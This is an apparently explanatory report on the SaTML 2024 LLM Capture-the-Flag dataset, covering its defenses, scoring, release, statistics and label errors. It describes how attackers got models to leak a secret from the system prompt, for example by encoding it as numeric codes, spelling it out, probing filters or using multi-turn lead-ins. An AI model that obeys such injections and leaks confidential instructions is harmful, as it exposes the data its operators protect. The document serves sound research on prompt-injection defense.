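# The SaTML 2024 LLM Capture-the-Flag Dataset: Contents, Release and Later Research Use

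## How the competition produced the data

The SaTML 2024 LLM Capture-the-Flag was a security competition that ran from November 2023 to March 2024 alongside the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). In a capture-the-flag contest, teams try to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a system that someone else is protecting. In this competition the flag was a random six-character string, called the secret, in the instructions given to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some teams wrote defenses to protect the secret, and others, often the same people, tried to get the model to reveal it. The organizers recorded the attackers' conversations with the model and later published 137,063 of them, together with the 44 defenses the attackers faced.

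A chatbot built on a language model normally has a system prompt, which contains instructions and information that the application gives the model before the user writes anything. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the organizers' report, gives the example of a rule to answer only questions about billing. No established method guarantees that a model will follow such a rule when a user tries to get around it. Prompt injection is text written to make a model override its application's instructions or leak what they contain. The attacker usually types this text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and an innocent user may trigger it. The competition covered only direct prompt injection aimed at leaking the contents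 of the system prompt.

Success is easy to check because the attacker submits a guess and the server compares it with the stored secret string. For many other attacks on language models, someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful enough to count. Six characters drawn from 62 letters and digits allow about 56.8 billion strings, so ten random guesses have only about a 1 in 5.7 billion chance of including the right one. The check also works when the model reveals the secret spelled out or encoded, because the attacker decodes it before submitting a guess.

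### Organizers and aims

The core organizers came from ETH Zurich, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, and Microsoft. The competition's website, SaTML 2024 LLM CTF, lists thirteen organizers. The report's author list is longer and partly different because the organizers invited winning participants to join. Its descriptions of the best entries therefore come in part from the people who made them.

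Debenedetti and colleagues say the competition aimed to collect a comprehensive dataset for future research and to learn the strengths and limitations of the language models of the time. On the website, the organizers asked more narrowly whether some simple combination of prompting and filtering could withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense they face. They wanted a simple defense because application developers cannot always be expected to install complex protections.

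Earlier projects had collected prompt injections on a large scale, but with more restrictions. In the 2023 HackAPrompt competition, the organizers wrote the defenses and attackers could send only one message. In the online game Tensor Trust, players wrote defenses for one another to attack, but only as prompts. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted defenders who were competing to win, defenses that included working filters, and conversations of any length.

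### Timetable

The organizers moved most of the dates at least once. The table lists the original and final dates from the website. Deadlines were at 23:59 UTC−12.

| Stage | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and platform open | 16 November 2023 | 16 November 2023 |
| Deadline for defenses | 15 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 |
| Reconnaissance begins | 18 January | 27 January |
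| Evaluation begins | 25 January | 4 February |
| Attack phase ends | 29 February | 3 March |
| Winners announced | 4 March | 4 March |

Software faults caused much of the delay. Debenedetti, Paleka and colleagues were still building the platform while the competition ran, according to *LLM CTF* (2023), their notes to its code. From 3 to 8 January, a new debugging feature sent the model several of its own messages in a row where it should have received one, as the organizers told participants in *LLM CTF Updates* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024). They extended the deadlines by two days and added to the teams' budgets. A second fault, in the handling of longer conversations, then pushed the defense deadline to 24 January. Both faults occurred in the defense phase, so they did not corrupt the published chats, which all come from the attack phase. But some teams may have tuned their defenses on misleading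 tests.

### The defense phase

Every registered team received $20 in credits for querying the models. A team could defend OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, Meta's llama-2-70b-chat, or both, with a separate defense for each. Until 9 January the organizers had expected teams to use a single defense for both models, but they changed this after participants objected.

A defense had up to three parts, each of at most 512 characters. The only required part was the defense prompt. It followed a general paragraph telling the model to be helpful and safe and a sentence stating the secret, neither of which teams could change. The other two parts were optional filters, which acted on every reply before the attacker saw it. The Python filter was a program that received the conversation, the model's reply and the secret, and returned a replacement reply. The LLM filter was a second model call, with instructions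 for checking or rewriting the reply. If a team used both filters, it chose their order, and the second received the first one's output.

*SaTML 2024 LLM CTF Write-up* (Repossi, 2024), a competitor's account, describes a typical example of a defense. The defense prompt told the model to keep the secret private and to pretend that a decoy string was the real one. The LLM filter's prompt repeated the pretence and included an instruction to remove the real string. Finally, the Python filter deleted the secret if it appeared intact or with its characters separated by dots, hyphens, spaces or a few other marks.

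The organizers banned one family of defenses that would probably have worked very well. A team could have used the Python filter to copy the whole conversation into the LLM filter, and had that second call write the answer without needing to see the secret. *Rules clarification and cash prize increase* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2023) ruled out any design that put the secret beyond the reach of the conversation. The organizers were studying how to protect information that the answering model can see. That is reasonable for a study of prompting and filtering, but the competition therefore didn't test the most obvious engineering remedy, which is to keep confidential data away from the model that talks to the user.

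A defense also had to leave the model useful, because one that refused every request could not be broken. The organizers tested each entry on questions from two academic benchmarks, MMLU and ARB, and teams could test their defenses beforehand on a somewhat different sample. The organizers also held ordinary conversations with the defended models. *Defense submission deadline soon* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024) gives the examples of asking when George Washington was born and asking for a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The organizers could disqualify a defense for giving very short answers, ceasing to reply after a set number of messages, or replying in an unnatural format. They set the thresholds leniently and said they would act only on severe and consistent damage to the model's usefulness.

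Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defenses. The organizers accepted 44 of them after the utility evaluation, so the other 28 were never attacked.

Three of the accepted defenses changed after the attacks had begun. The organizers had mistakenly told a few teams that replies entirely in capital letters were acceptable, although the rules forbade them. As they reported in SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024), they took the three defenses offline on 31 January and restored them the next day with minimal modifications. Two belonged to Hestia and RSLLM, which finished first and second among the defenders. Attackers who practiced on these defenses in the first days of reconnaissance were therefore working with slightly different versions from those later used for scoring.

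### The attack phase

The defenses were frozen from 27 January, with the exception just described, and the attackers could begin. In reconnaissance mode, chats did not affect a team's score, and attackers could hold as many with any defense as the server's rate limits and the cost of model calls allowed. A chat, here and in the dataset, is one recorded conversation between an attacker and a defended model, with one or more attacker messages. Evaluation, the scored mode, opened on 4 February. Each defense now protected a fixed secret, and every chat carried a points penalty. Reconnaissance stayed open throughout, so a team that failed in a scored chat could practice on the same defense before trying again.

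Attackers could not read the defense prompt or the filters and had to infer them from the replies, which free practice made feasible. Repossi reports that other teams noticed during the practice period that the defense kept producing the same decoy. Once they told the model to ignore that string, even simple attacks worked. The organizers chose this order of play because they regarded the problem as one of security, where a defender has to commit first and an attacker can study the result.

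The dataset contains chats from 65 attacking teams, 35 of which extracted at least one secret. Attackers broke all 44 defenses, but each defense was a short text, fixed in advance, that had to withstand five weeks of attacks from dozens of teams with nearly unlimited practice.

### How the scoring shaped the chats

A team that extracted a secret in evaluation earned a base score for that defense:

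base score = max(0, 1050 − 50 × number of scored chats the team had opened with it)

A team that succeeded in its first chat received 1,000 points. Each additional chat lowered this by 50, so a team that needed twenty chats received 50 points and one that needed twenty-one received none. Teams also had ten guesses for each defense, and ten wrong guesses reduced the base score to zero.

The first three teams to extract a given secret received bonuses of 200, 100 and 50 points. The organizers then multiplied the sum of a team's base score and bonus by 0.85 once for each team that extracted the secret, including the team being scored. For example, a team that was first to extract a secret and needed three chats had a base score of 900 and a bonus of 200. If only one other team succeeded, the first team earned 1,100 × 0.85², or about 795 points. If twenty teams succeeded in all, the multiplier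 fell to about 0.04 and the first team earned about 43 points. Attackers therefore had much more to gain from the few defenses that were hard to break than from the many easy ones.

Because many defenses were easy, the bonus encouraged teams to prepare attacks in advance and submit them the second evaluation opened, which favored teams in convenient time zones and threatened to overwhelm the server. On opening day, the organizers announced in SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024) that the bonus for later teams would decline gradually over the first day or so. A day later Together AI, the company hosting the Llama model, had an outage, and the organizers extended the decline to four days for defenses on that model. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *TogetherAI API, updates on scoreboard, and minor scoring issue* (2024) also corrects the overall ranking. Teams scored nothing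 on their own defenses, so a team that had submitted two could attack only 42 of the 44. From then on the organizers counted each attacker's best 42 results.

Debenedetti and colleagues state that the rule changes did not affect the dataset. This is fair for the contents of the records, but the scoring system as a whole strongly influenced what the attackers chose to do, which matters when interpreting the chats.

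Attackers did better if they experimented during reconnaissance and made few attempts during evaluation. WreckTheLine, the winning attackers, prepared thoroughly, broke more than 30 defenses on the first scored day and finished the rest within a week, according to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024). Hestia broke 42 defenses, as many as the winners, but used more interactions and came third, behind a team that had broken 41. A scored chat that succeeds at the first attempt may therefore follow a long series of practice chats, so the number of scored attempts is a poor measure of how hard the defense was to break.

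The competition also deducted points per chat, regardless of the number of messages. In evaluation, a team whose first message failed could continue the same conversation without losing more points, while starting a new one meant losing another 50. Some of the longer scored conversations may be long as much because of this rule as because persisting helped.

Because teams had only ten guesses and decoys were common, they wanted to be sure a string was the secret before guessing it. Some teams found that a defense responded differently when a message led the model to output the true secret, and they used this difference to test candidate strings. In these chats, the attacker already has the secret and is confirming it.

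### Two models from 2023

Newer models have long since replaced both target models. The competition's results show how two systems from 2023 behaved behind short, homemade protections, and they cannot be generalized to the models people use today.

Repeating the experiment has also become difficult. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and the model no longer appears among the company's entries for upcoming shutdowns. One of the two replacements OpenAI suggested, gpt-5-mini, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. During the February 2024 outage, the organizers refused to move the Llama model to another host, for the sake of reproducibility. Together AI withdrew llama-2-70b-chat from its shared service on 22 August 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page, and Microsoft scheduled the model's retirement from its own service for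 30 June 2025. However, Meta had published the model's weights, so researchers with suitable hardware can still run the Llama defenses themselves.

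## What was released, under what license and for what purpose

Debenedetti and colleagues released the data in June 2024, three months after the attack phase ended. They published their report on the competition later that year in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The report came with a data card, a short structured description of a dataset's contents, origin, risks and upkeep.

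The dataset is on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. It has two parts, which the organizers call splits. One contains the 44 accepted defenses and the other contains the 137,063 chats from the attack phase. Anyone who wants separate training and test sets, which is what "splits" usually means in machine learning, has to make them.

On a copy of the competition's website, LLM CTF, the organizers announce a dataset of 72 defenses and 144,838 chats, but in their report they give totals of 44 and 137,063. Teams submitted 72 defenses in all, and the organizers write in both places that teams could attack 44. They don't explain the difference in either total. Researchers who use the data should count the records in their own copy and state the number.

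### What a record contains

Each record in the defenses split links a defense to a team and a target model. It contains an identifier, the defense prompt and any filters the team used, with each filter's type (Python or LLM) and the full text of its code or prompt. Readers of the dataset therefore have more information about each defense than the people who broke it had. Debenedetti and colleagues also print the fixed text that came before every defense prompt, so a researcher can reassemble the complete system prompt, attach the filters and run the defense on another model.

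The chats split has more fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| User | A random identifier for the attacker |
| Secret | The six-character string, with any guesses the attacker submitted |
| Model | The target model |
| Defense | The team that wrote the defense |
| History | Every message in order, with the stages of each reply |
| `is_evaluation` | True for a scored chat, false for reconnaissance |
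| `was_successful_secret_extraction` | True if the attacker submitted a correct guess for this chat |

The examples in Debenedetti and colleagues' paper omit some linking fields. In the dataset, every defense and every secret has its own identifier, and each chat includes both identifiers, so a researcher can look up the full text of the defense an attacker faced.

For each reply, the history contains the text the attacker saw and the steps that led to it. The first step is the model's raw reply, and each later step is the output of one filter, in the order the filters ran.

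For a chat to be flagged as successful, the attacker had to get the secret from the model, submit it and name the chat it came from. This procedure produced a small number of misleading labels.

### A failed attack, step by step

In the data card, Debenedetti and colleagues include one unsuccessful chat and the defense it faced, which a team called CyberSentinels wrote for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. The defense prompt was a polite greeting that promised, in general terms, not to share confidential information. It did not mention the secret. In this scored chat, the attacker sent a single message that combined a fictional framing with a request to complete a passage, and submitted no guess.

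The model's raw reply contained the secret twice, first as an intact string completing the passage and then as six characters listed one at a time with their numeric codes. The Python filter searched the reply for the secret, ignoring capitalization, found the intact copy and replaced the entire reply with a short stock refusal. The LLM filter had instructions to return a longer apology and suggest another topic if the text contained a phrase from that refusal, so the attacker saw only the apology.

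Someone who saw only the attacker's view of this chat would probably conclude that the model had refused. The raw reply shows that the defense prompt failed completely and that a simple text search protected the secret. The success flag is false because the system as a whole kept the secret, so a researcher studying the model's behavior has to look at the raw reply from the first step.

The outcome also depended partly on luck. The published code searches only for the six characters as an unbroken string. If the model had listed the characters separately without including the intact string, the Python filter would have passed the reply on. The LLM filter would then have been instructed to repeat it unchanged, and the secret would probably have reached the attacker. The final reply also contained the markup tags that the LLM filter's prompt placed around the text. An attentive attacker could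 have inferred from these tags that a second model call was rewriting the replies.

In the report, Debenedetti and colleagues also print a successful chat from the reconnaissance phase against Hestia, the second-ranked defense. The attacker got the model to output the secret as numeric character codes. Hestia's Python filter checked for many altered forms of the secret but not this one, so it left the text unchanged. The attacker then decoded the numbers and submitted the correct string. The record also shows that attackers could submit guesses in practice chats, so a successful extraction in the dataset may not have earned any points.

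Researchers can make the same comparison across the dataset by searching every raw reply for the secret. This would find leaks that the filters caught, which the success flag misses, but not secrets that the model encoded or spelled out, as in the Hestia chat. It would also match replies that only repeated a string the attacker had typed as a test, so a careful count would exclude chats where the attacker wrote the secret first.

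### License, consent and the risk of misuse

Debenedetti and colleagues published the dataset under the MIT license, a permissive license common in open-source software. Anyone may copy, change, redistribute or sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and the license text. The license does not restrict how the material is used, so a company may train a commercial product on the chats. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, included the dataset in a merged collection. They used only openly downloadable, MIT-licensed datasets so that they could redistribute the whole collection.

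Participants saw a notice in the competition rules and in the chat interface. By using the interface or the API, they accepted that the organizers could use their interactions for research and "potentially" open-source them. Debenedetti and colleagues write in their report that participants accepted that all chats would become public at the end of the competition, which is a stronger condition than the one in the notice. After announcing the winners in March 2024, the organizers stated on the website that they planned to release all the conversations.

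Debenedetti and colleagues report that they found no sensitive human attributes, such as health or religion, in the data, but they do not describe how they checked. The risk is probably low because attackers had little reason to write about themselves while trying to obtain a random string. But attackers could type whatever they liked, so a project that needs a firm guarantee would have to run its own check.

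The organizers acknowledge that people could misuse the chats to develop stronger prompt injections or to train models that break deployed defenses automatically. They published the dataset because they considered these risks very limited, given its narrow focus, and smaller than the benefit to researchers and open-source developers.

The argument from narrowness is weaker than it may seem, because a method for obtaining a random six-character string may work outside the competition even though the string itself is useless there. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) found that strategies from their own online game made it easier to construct attacks on real applications built on language models, although the applications were quite different from the game. The argument from benefit is stronger, since defenders also need examples of attacks that get past filters, and few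 were public in 2024.

### Maintenance and code

The data card lists the dataset's maintenance as limited. The organizers will fix technical faults and consider errors case by case, but they plan no major updates or new versions. If they run another competition on the platform, they will release its data as a separate dataset. This suits a historical record, because results from different years should refer to the same chats, but it leaves researchers to handle most label problems on their own.

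The organizers released two sets of code separately from the data. One is a small collection of programs for loading and exploring the dataset. The other is the competition platform, also under the MIT license, which others can use to run similar contests or smaller ones for teaching.

In the report, Debenedetti and colleagues describe the platform as easy to adapt, but their notes to the code list making it easier to reuse for other contests among the improvements still to do, along with simplifying some of its data structures and writing proper tests. A new organizer would therefore have a working base that needs some engineering. The platform ran on a single cloud machine with 64 GB of memory and 32 virtual processors, which was enough for most of the competition but a little slow at the busiest times. As of November 2024, nobody had changed the code since 20 March 2024.

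### What set it apart in 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that complex filters and multi-turn conversations set their data apart. The HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust papers support both claims, though the term "multi-turn" needs to be read with some care.

HackAPrompt was much larger, with more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 participants across ten challenges (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). The attacker had to make the model output either a fixed phrase or a hidden key. Some challenges had filters, but these blocked certain words in the attacker's message, whereas the SaTML filters acted on the model's reply.

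Tensor Trust is closer in size, with 126,808 attacks, and has far more defenses, at 46,457. Each defense consisted of an access code and two pieces of text, one placed before the attacker's message and one after. Toyer and colleagues also claim "multi-step attacks" for their dataset, by which they mean a player's series of separate attempts, which a researcher can reconstruct from the player identifiers and times in the records. The model started afresh on each attempt. In a SaTML chat, the model received the whole conversation so far, so an attacker could use earlier harmless questions to influence a later answer.

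Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) also compared their dataset with Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a model, and noted that most of Gandalf's data was private. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) have since released 279,000 attacks from the game in *Gandalf the Red*, but Damianakis and Psounis report that the raw logs, with more than 40 million submissions, remain private.

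### Intended uses

The organizers hoped that researchers would use the data as a benchmark for new methods. The simplest way to do this is to send the recorded attack messages to a new model or defense and count how many succeed. A high count would show that the system fails against attacks that are already public. A low count would be less informative, because attackers wrote many of the messages for a particular defense on one of two models, and those messages may not work elsewhere. A fixed set of old messages also cannot provide adaptive attacks, which Debenedetti and colleagues conclude from the competition are necessary to assess a defense accurately.

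Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the data could also help with protections other than prompting and filtering, including methods that require access to the model itself. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, here to make it better at keeping secrets. Those examples should be selected by the model's stored raw replies rather than by the success flag. The CyberSentinels chat, for instance, is labeled a failed attack, but its raw reply contains a leak. Training a model to imitate the raw replies from all unsuccessful chats would therefore include some leaks.

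Another proposal is to detect attacks from a model's internals, the numerical values it computes while processing text. Researchers would compare these values for successful and unsuccessful attacks and look for a pattern that reveals an attack. The dataset contains only text, so they would first have to run the conversations through a model whose internals they can read. They can do this with the Llama model, whose weights are public. For the chats with OpenAI's model, they would have to use a different model, which might respond differently to the same messages.

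The full conversations could also help researchers design protections that check several turns together. A filter that checks each message separately may allow a harmless opening question or a request for a single character, but one that checks the whole conversation could detect that the requests add up to the secret.

The organizers acknowledge a limit that applies to all of these uses. The data covers only the extraction of a secret, and many of the attacks and defenses rely on the secret being six characters long. Filtering is relatively easy when the filter can search for a known short string. Developers who want to stop a model from spreading misinformation or disclosing another customer's records have no such string, so a filter that does well on this data may be of little use to them.

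Finally, Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to study how each team's attacks developed and why some succeeded, especially against the harder defenses. The data helps with this because it includes both the scored chats and the practice chats in which teams tried out ideas. However, the data card lists no timestamps for the chats, whereas Tensor Trust's records include them. To follow a team's progress, a researcher would need another way to put its chats in order.

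## What the recorded chats show and where they mislead

Debenedetti and colleagues report that attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 of the 137,063 published chats, or 4%. Almost half of the attacking teams never succeeded, yet the attackers as a group broke all 44 defenses. The low success rate is compatible with the breach of every defense because the rate counts chats, not defenses. Taken alone, the 4% rate may suggest that the defenses mostly worked, and the breach of all 44 may suggest that none did.

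### Success per chat and success per defense

Each defense faced about 3,100 chats on average, and one success was enough to break it. If every chat had an independent 4% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking a defense within 17 chats and a 98% chance within 100.

The real chats were not independent. Debenedetti and colleagues count 1,186 pairs of a team and a defense it attacked, an average of about 116 chats per pair. If every chat had the same 4% chance of success, almost every pair with that many chats would include a success, but only 610 pairs (51%) do. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap, since a team that tried a defense only two or three times had little chance of succeeding. Successes probably also clustered, because a team that found a working method could use it again. The 610 pairs average nine successful chats each.

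Defenses also differed greatly in strength. Many teams broke most of them, according to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, but in scored play Hestia's two defenses fell only three times in total. RSLLM's Llama defense fell to five teams and WreckTheLine's to six. WreckTheLine broke every defense except its own, so it must have been the only team to break one of Hestia's two. Without WreckTheLine, 43 of the 44 defenses would have fallen in scored play.

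The 4% figure also depends on how teams used their free practice. It includes chats in which attackers only probed a filter, collected decoys or confirmed a string they already had. A team that spent 99 chats studying a defense and extracted the secret in the 100th has a success rate of 1%, although it beat the defense.

A more recent competition, on newer models, produced a similar pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats, about 3%, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 13% of those succeeded, so the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt.

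Repeated attempts make attacks more likely to succeed against newer models too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so these were not independent either.

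For a developer, the number of attempts an attacker needs is often more useful than either percentage. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a later competition that some of the same people organized. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against a language model that judged incoming emails as against simpler text classifiers. The SaTML data allow only a rougher comparison, because without timestamps it is hard to tell how many chats came before a team's first success.

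### How many different attacks the data contain

The chats begin with 40,878 distinct first messages, or 30% of the number of chats. The first 20 characters of these messages take 6,402 distinct forms, just under 5% of the number of chats. Debenedetti and colleagues infer that many teams started from a common structure and tried variations on it. Teams also had good reasons to reuse messages, since an attack that worked on one defense was worth trying on the others, and a language model may answer the same message differently the second time.

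Both measures are crude. Changing one character produces a new first message, so 40,878 probably overstates the number of different ideas. The 20-character count can be too low, because unrelated attacks may start with the same few words, or too high, because a small edit at the start makes an old attack look new. Neither measure covers later messages, so two chats with the same harmless greeting count as one opening even if they later use different methods.

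For comparison, Abdelnabi and colleagues collected 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 unique prompts (45%). Unlike the SaTML organizers, they also blocked close variants of earlier attacks in their second phase, which forced participants to find new ones.

The same first message often succeeded in one chat and failed in another. Successful chats have 1,548 distinct first messages, of which 1,338 also opened unsuccessful chats and 210 did not. Unsuccessful chats have 40,668 distinct first messages. The outcome depended on the defense, on chance and on what the attacker wrote next, so the first message alone gives a program little basis for predicting success.

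Because of this repetition, a researcher who splits the chats at random to train and test a detector will put near-copies of the same attack in both sets, and the detector will seem better at recognizing new attacks than it is. Keeping all of a team's chats in the same set would reduce the problem, though teams may also have arrived at similar attacks independently. Removing exact duplicates, as some later users of the data have done, leaves the reworded versions in place.

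### Whether longer conversations worked better

About 82% of all chats have only one attacker message, as do 68% of the successful ones. However, Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that multi-turn conversations are important for successful attacks and that single-message safety benchmarks are inadequate.

| Attacker messages | Share of all chats | Share of successful chats | Approximate success rate |
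|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 67.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| 4–7 | 4.4% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| More than 7 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The rates in the last column are this report's own calculations from the organizers' rounded percentages and the total numbers of chats, so they could be off by a few tenths of a point. The rates rise steadily up to seven messages and then fall by about half.

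These differences do not prove that more messages cause success, because attackers chose when to continue. In practice mode, attackers who met a flat refusal could start again without losing points, while a partial answer gave them reason to continue. Longer chats may therefore have been more promising from the start. Stronger teams may also have preferred longer chats, or used them mainly against certain defenses. The scoring rules encouraged teams to continue a scored chat even when it was going badly, which may help explain the low success rate after seven messages.

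Longer chats also gave attackers more chances. Per message, the shortest chats had the highest success rate. Chats with only one message succeeded 3.3% of the time, while the 11.4% success rate for chats with four to seven messages is at most 2.9% per message.

A fairer test would compare long and short chats by the same team against the same defense. Researchers could also take successful long chats against Llama defenses and send the last attacker message on its own. If that message usually failed, it would be much better evidence that the earlier conversation mattered.

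The existing figures support a weaker version of the organizers' conclusion. About 1,760 successful chats contain more than one attacker message, so a benchmark that allows only one would leave out nearly a third of the recorded successes.

### What the winners reported

The organizers' report also describes the methods of the three best defense teams and the three best attack teams. These accounts offer explanations that can't be drawn from the counts, but they cover only the winners, rely partly on the winners' own descriptions and include no controlled comparisons.

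All three winning defense teams put decoy secrets in their prompts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that such workarounds probably work better than trying to protect the real secret directly. Decoys made attackers work harder, but the best attackers learned to get past them. Other defenses used decoys too, so it is unclear how much decoys contributed to the winners' results. All 44 defense prompts are public, so a researcher could compare defenses with and without decoys.

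Filters sometimes leaked information about the secret. When a Python filter replaced characters that occurred in the secret, attackers could ask simple questions about the alphabet and see which letters had changed. The winning defenders had little trust in LLM filters. Hestia used one only to restore capital letters, because it made unwanted edits when given more complex instructions, and WreckTheLine used none. RSLLM instructed its filter to refuse suspicious replies but did not rely on this, because adaptive attacks could get around it.

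Hestia's members observed that six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. They thought GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade but, once persuaded, could encode the secret in complicated ways that filters missed. Llama-2 was easier to persuade but usually altered the secret only slightly, so filters could catch it. The successful chat against Hestia's own GPT-3.5 defense, in which the model turned the secret into numeric codes, fits this explanation. Still, seven defenses are a small sample, and six of seven is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 44 defenses used each model.

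The winning attackers mainly disguised their requests, asked for the secret in an altered form, or led up to the request with harmless questions. As Damianakis and Psounis point out, the organizers' report only describes these methods and gives example chats. It does not measure how often teams used each method or how often it worked.

### Errors in the success label

Debenedetti and colleagues found two situations in which the success flag is misleading. Some attackers gathered a secret over several chats, for example one character at a time, and only the last chat is flagged as a success. Others obtained the secret in one chat but did not submit it there, perhaps because they suspected a decoy. They later submitted it from a new, empty chat, so the empty chat counts as a success and the chat with the leak counts as a failure.

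The organizers checked a sample, found both cases rare and consider them noise. This is reasonable for the overall success rate, which hardly changes because each of these extractions still produces one successful chat. The errors matter more to anyone studying or training on the successful chats. One percent of the dataset is about 1,370 chats, or a quarter of all the successes, so an error that is rare overall could be fairly common among the successes. The organizers do not report their sample size or the error rate they found.

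Correcting the success labels automatically is difficult because attackers often had the model disguise the secret to get it past a filter. Empty chats should be easier to find, so removing them from the successful group would be a sensible first step. The practice chats may also contain unlabeled successes, because teams gained nothing by submitting the secrets they obtained there.

### One narrow task

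The organizers acknowledge that the dataset's scope is narrow, but defend it as a test bed for prompt injection in a setting where defenses still performed poorly. They also argue that defenders failed even though their job was unusually easy, since they knew exactly which short string to protect.

This argument is persuasive as a warning about filters, but the short string also helped attackers. A model can spell out or encode six characters in a single reply, while getting a long document past a filter this way would take much more effort. The length limits and the ban on later changes also constrained the defenders. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded company could do to protect other kinds of data.

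The security company HiddenLayer argues in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) that capture-the-flag contests produce attacks with very narrow goals that do not match real-world data. It advises against using the HackAPrompt data, in which many prompts try to make a model print a taunt, and another large contest dataset. The article does not mention the SaTML dataset, and it ends by recommending protection and testing services that HiddenLayer sells.

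To support its criticism, HiddenLayer reports that three language models refused HackAPrompt prompts less often than malicious prompts from datasets it considers better. But it also acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks cause few refusals, because the model complies. A low refusal rate alone therefore cannot show that an attack is weak.

Researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, make a similar criticism but aren't selling a product. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) argue that HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust can create a false sense of security, because a detector may learn to recognize the style of a game and still miss real attempts to steal data. Their own test set includes 770 harmless messages from real public-service chatbots, but its 159 attacks come from an automated system rather than real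 attackers, so they are artificial in a different way.

This criticism applies less to the SaTML data than to HackAPrompt in one respect, because extracting confidential text from a system prompt is closer to a real harm than making a model print a fixed phrase. A different weakness of the SaTML data for testing detectors is that the success flag does not separate malicious messages from harmless ones. Some teams opened with ordinary questions, so a researcher who treats every recorded message as an attack would penalize a detector for correctly letting those questions through.

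Attacks written for a narrow goal can be useful elsewhere, as with Tensor Trust. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected attacks on an email assistant and adapted them to other tasks, where they succeeded 37% of the time against a simplified coding agent and 28–45% in file management. The SaTML attacks would need a similar test on current models. *Position* (2025), a paper on the lack of progress in research on attacks against language models, argues that a rigorous evaluation of prompt injection requires a realistic agent environment. The SaTML models could only reply with text, so their chats contain no examples of an attacker making a model send an email, change a file or take any other action.

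## How later research has used, cited or missed the dataset

A search for later work on the SaTML chats found only one paper whose methods describe processing the records. The search covered a large preprint server, using the report's title, the dataset's identifier and the organizers' names, and also looked for attack detectors trained on the data. It found no study that trained or tested a detector on the chats or replayed them on newer models. There may well be other users, because the search would miss company projects, student theses and papers published elsewhere, and the MIT license does not require anyone to announce how they use the data. Some papers cite the dataset only for comparison, and others omit it although it would have been relevant.

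### A merged corpus of attacks

Damianakis and Psounis included the chats in PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They built it alongside PIAtlas, a taxonomy of the ways people construct prompt injections. They surveyed public datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept twenty that were free to download, had the MIT license and included some label for the attacks, even if only whether they succeeded. They then converted the datasets to a common format and deleted exact duplicates, which made up almost half of the original 868,374 records.

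The shared license allowed Damianakis and Psounis to put all the copyright notices in one file and release the merged corpus on the same terms. Other data in this field carry more conditions. For example, Pfister and colleagues describe a responsible-use license for their Gandalf data that forbids offensive security work without the system owner's consent. PICorpus also contains material from Lakera's games, which Damianakis and Psounis list as MIT-licensed. Lakera's terms may differ between releases, so they are worth checking before redistributing that material.

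Damianakis and Psounis extracted 131,637 submissions from the SaTML data. After duplicates were removed, 47,682 unique strings remained, which make up about 11% of PICorpus. The number of submissions is slightly below the number of published chats, which suggests roughly one string per chat. The strings cannot all be first messages, because the organizers counted only 40,878 distinct first messages. In some of the longer chats, the extraction probably took a later message or joined several. A later message may make little sense without the conversation before it, so researchers who use this part of PICorpus should compare some of its records with the original chats.

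Of the unique strings, 2,354 (4.9%) had succeeded, compared with 4% of the original chats. The rates differ because PICorpus counts each string once, however often teams sent it. The success rate in PICorpus for LLMail-Inject, the later competition on attacks against an email assistant, is 1.4%. An attack in LLMail-Inject had to complete more steps to count as a success, so the lower rate does not show that the SaTML defenses were three times as easy to beat.

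Damianakis and Psounis use the two competitions' combined success rate, about 2%, to support their hypothesis that successful attacks are extremely rare among all possible texts. The hypothesis is plausible, but the competition data add little support. People wrote the submissions with a purpose, so their success rate is a poor guide to that of random text. Many SaTML messages were also practice probes that nobody expected to reveal the secret.

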